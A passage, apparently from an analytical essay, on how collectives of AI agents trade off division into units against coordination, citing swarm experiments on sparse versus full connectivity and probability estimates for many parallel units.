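The usual reply is that a collective can divide itself into small units and recombine them when that helps. Bakker's other results support this. When each agent saw only three or six others, the swarm maintained several different programs for longer. After the fully connected swarms had stalled, the sparsely connected ones improved 5 to 16 times as much on the separate test. They also stopped the false improvement from spreading in 12 of 13 runs, whereas it spread in all four fully connected runs. Each arrangement had only a few runs, but a smaller set of runs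 with another model and another problem showed the same pattern.

Park and colleagues' teams did well with a shared folder that every member could read, which seems to conflict with Bakker's result. But Park and colleagues compared communication with none, while Bakker compared full communication with partial. Both results are possible if agents do best when they share only some of their work.

An AI collective can reorganise much more easily than a company. Its units have no careers or budgets to defend, and the centre can close one in seconds and give its hardware to another. Suppose it creates 1,000 units and each tries a different approach with a 1% chance of success. At least one will almost certainly succeed, while a rival with ten such units has less than a 10% chance. But if the copies of one model come up with only ten different approaches, the other 990 units duplicate work, and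 the larger collective's chance is no better than its rival's.

Recombining the units brings back the coordination costs that dividing them avoided. The centre has to recognise which unit succeeded, and this is easy for a proof in Lean but hard for a strategy that takes years to play out. Some decisions cannot be divided. If the collective gives such a decision to a single unit of 1,000 copies, a rival with only 1,000 copies can assign just as many to it.
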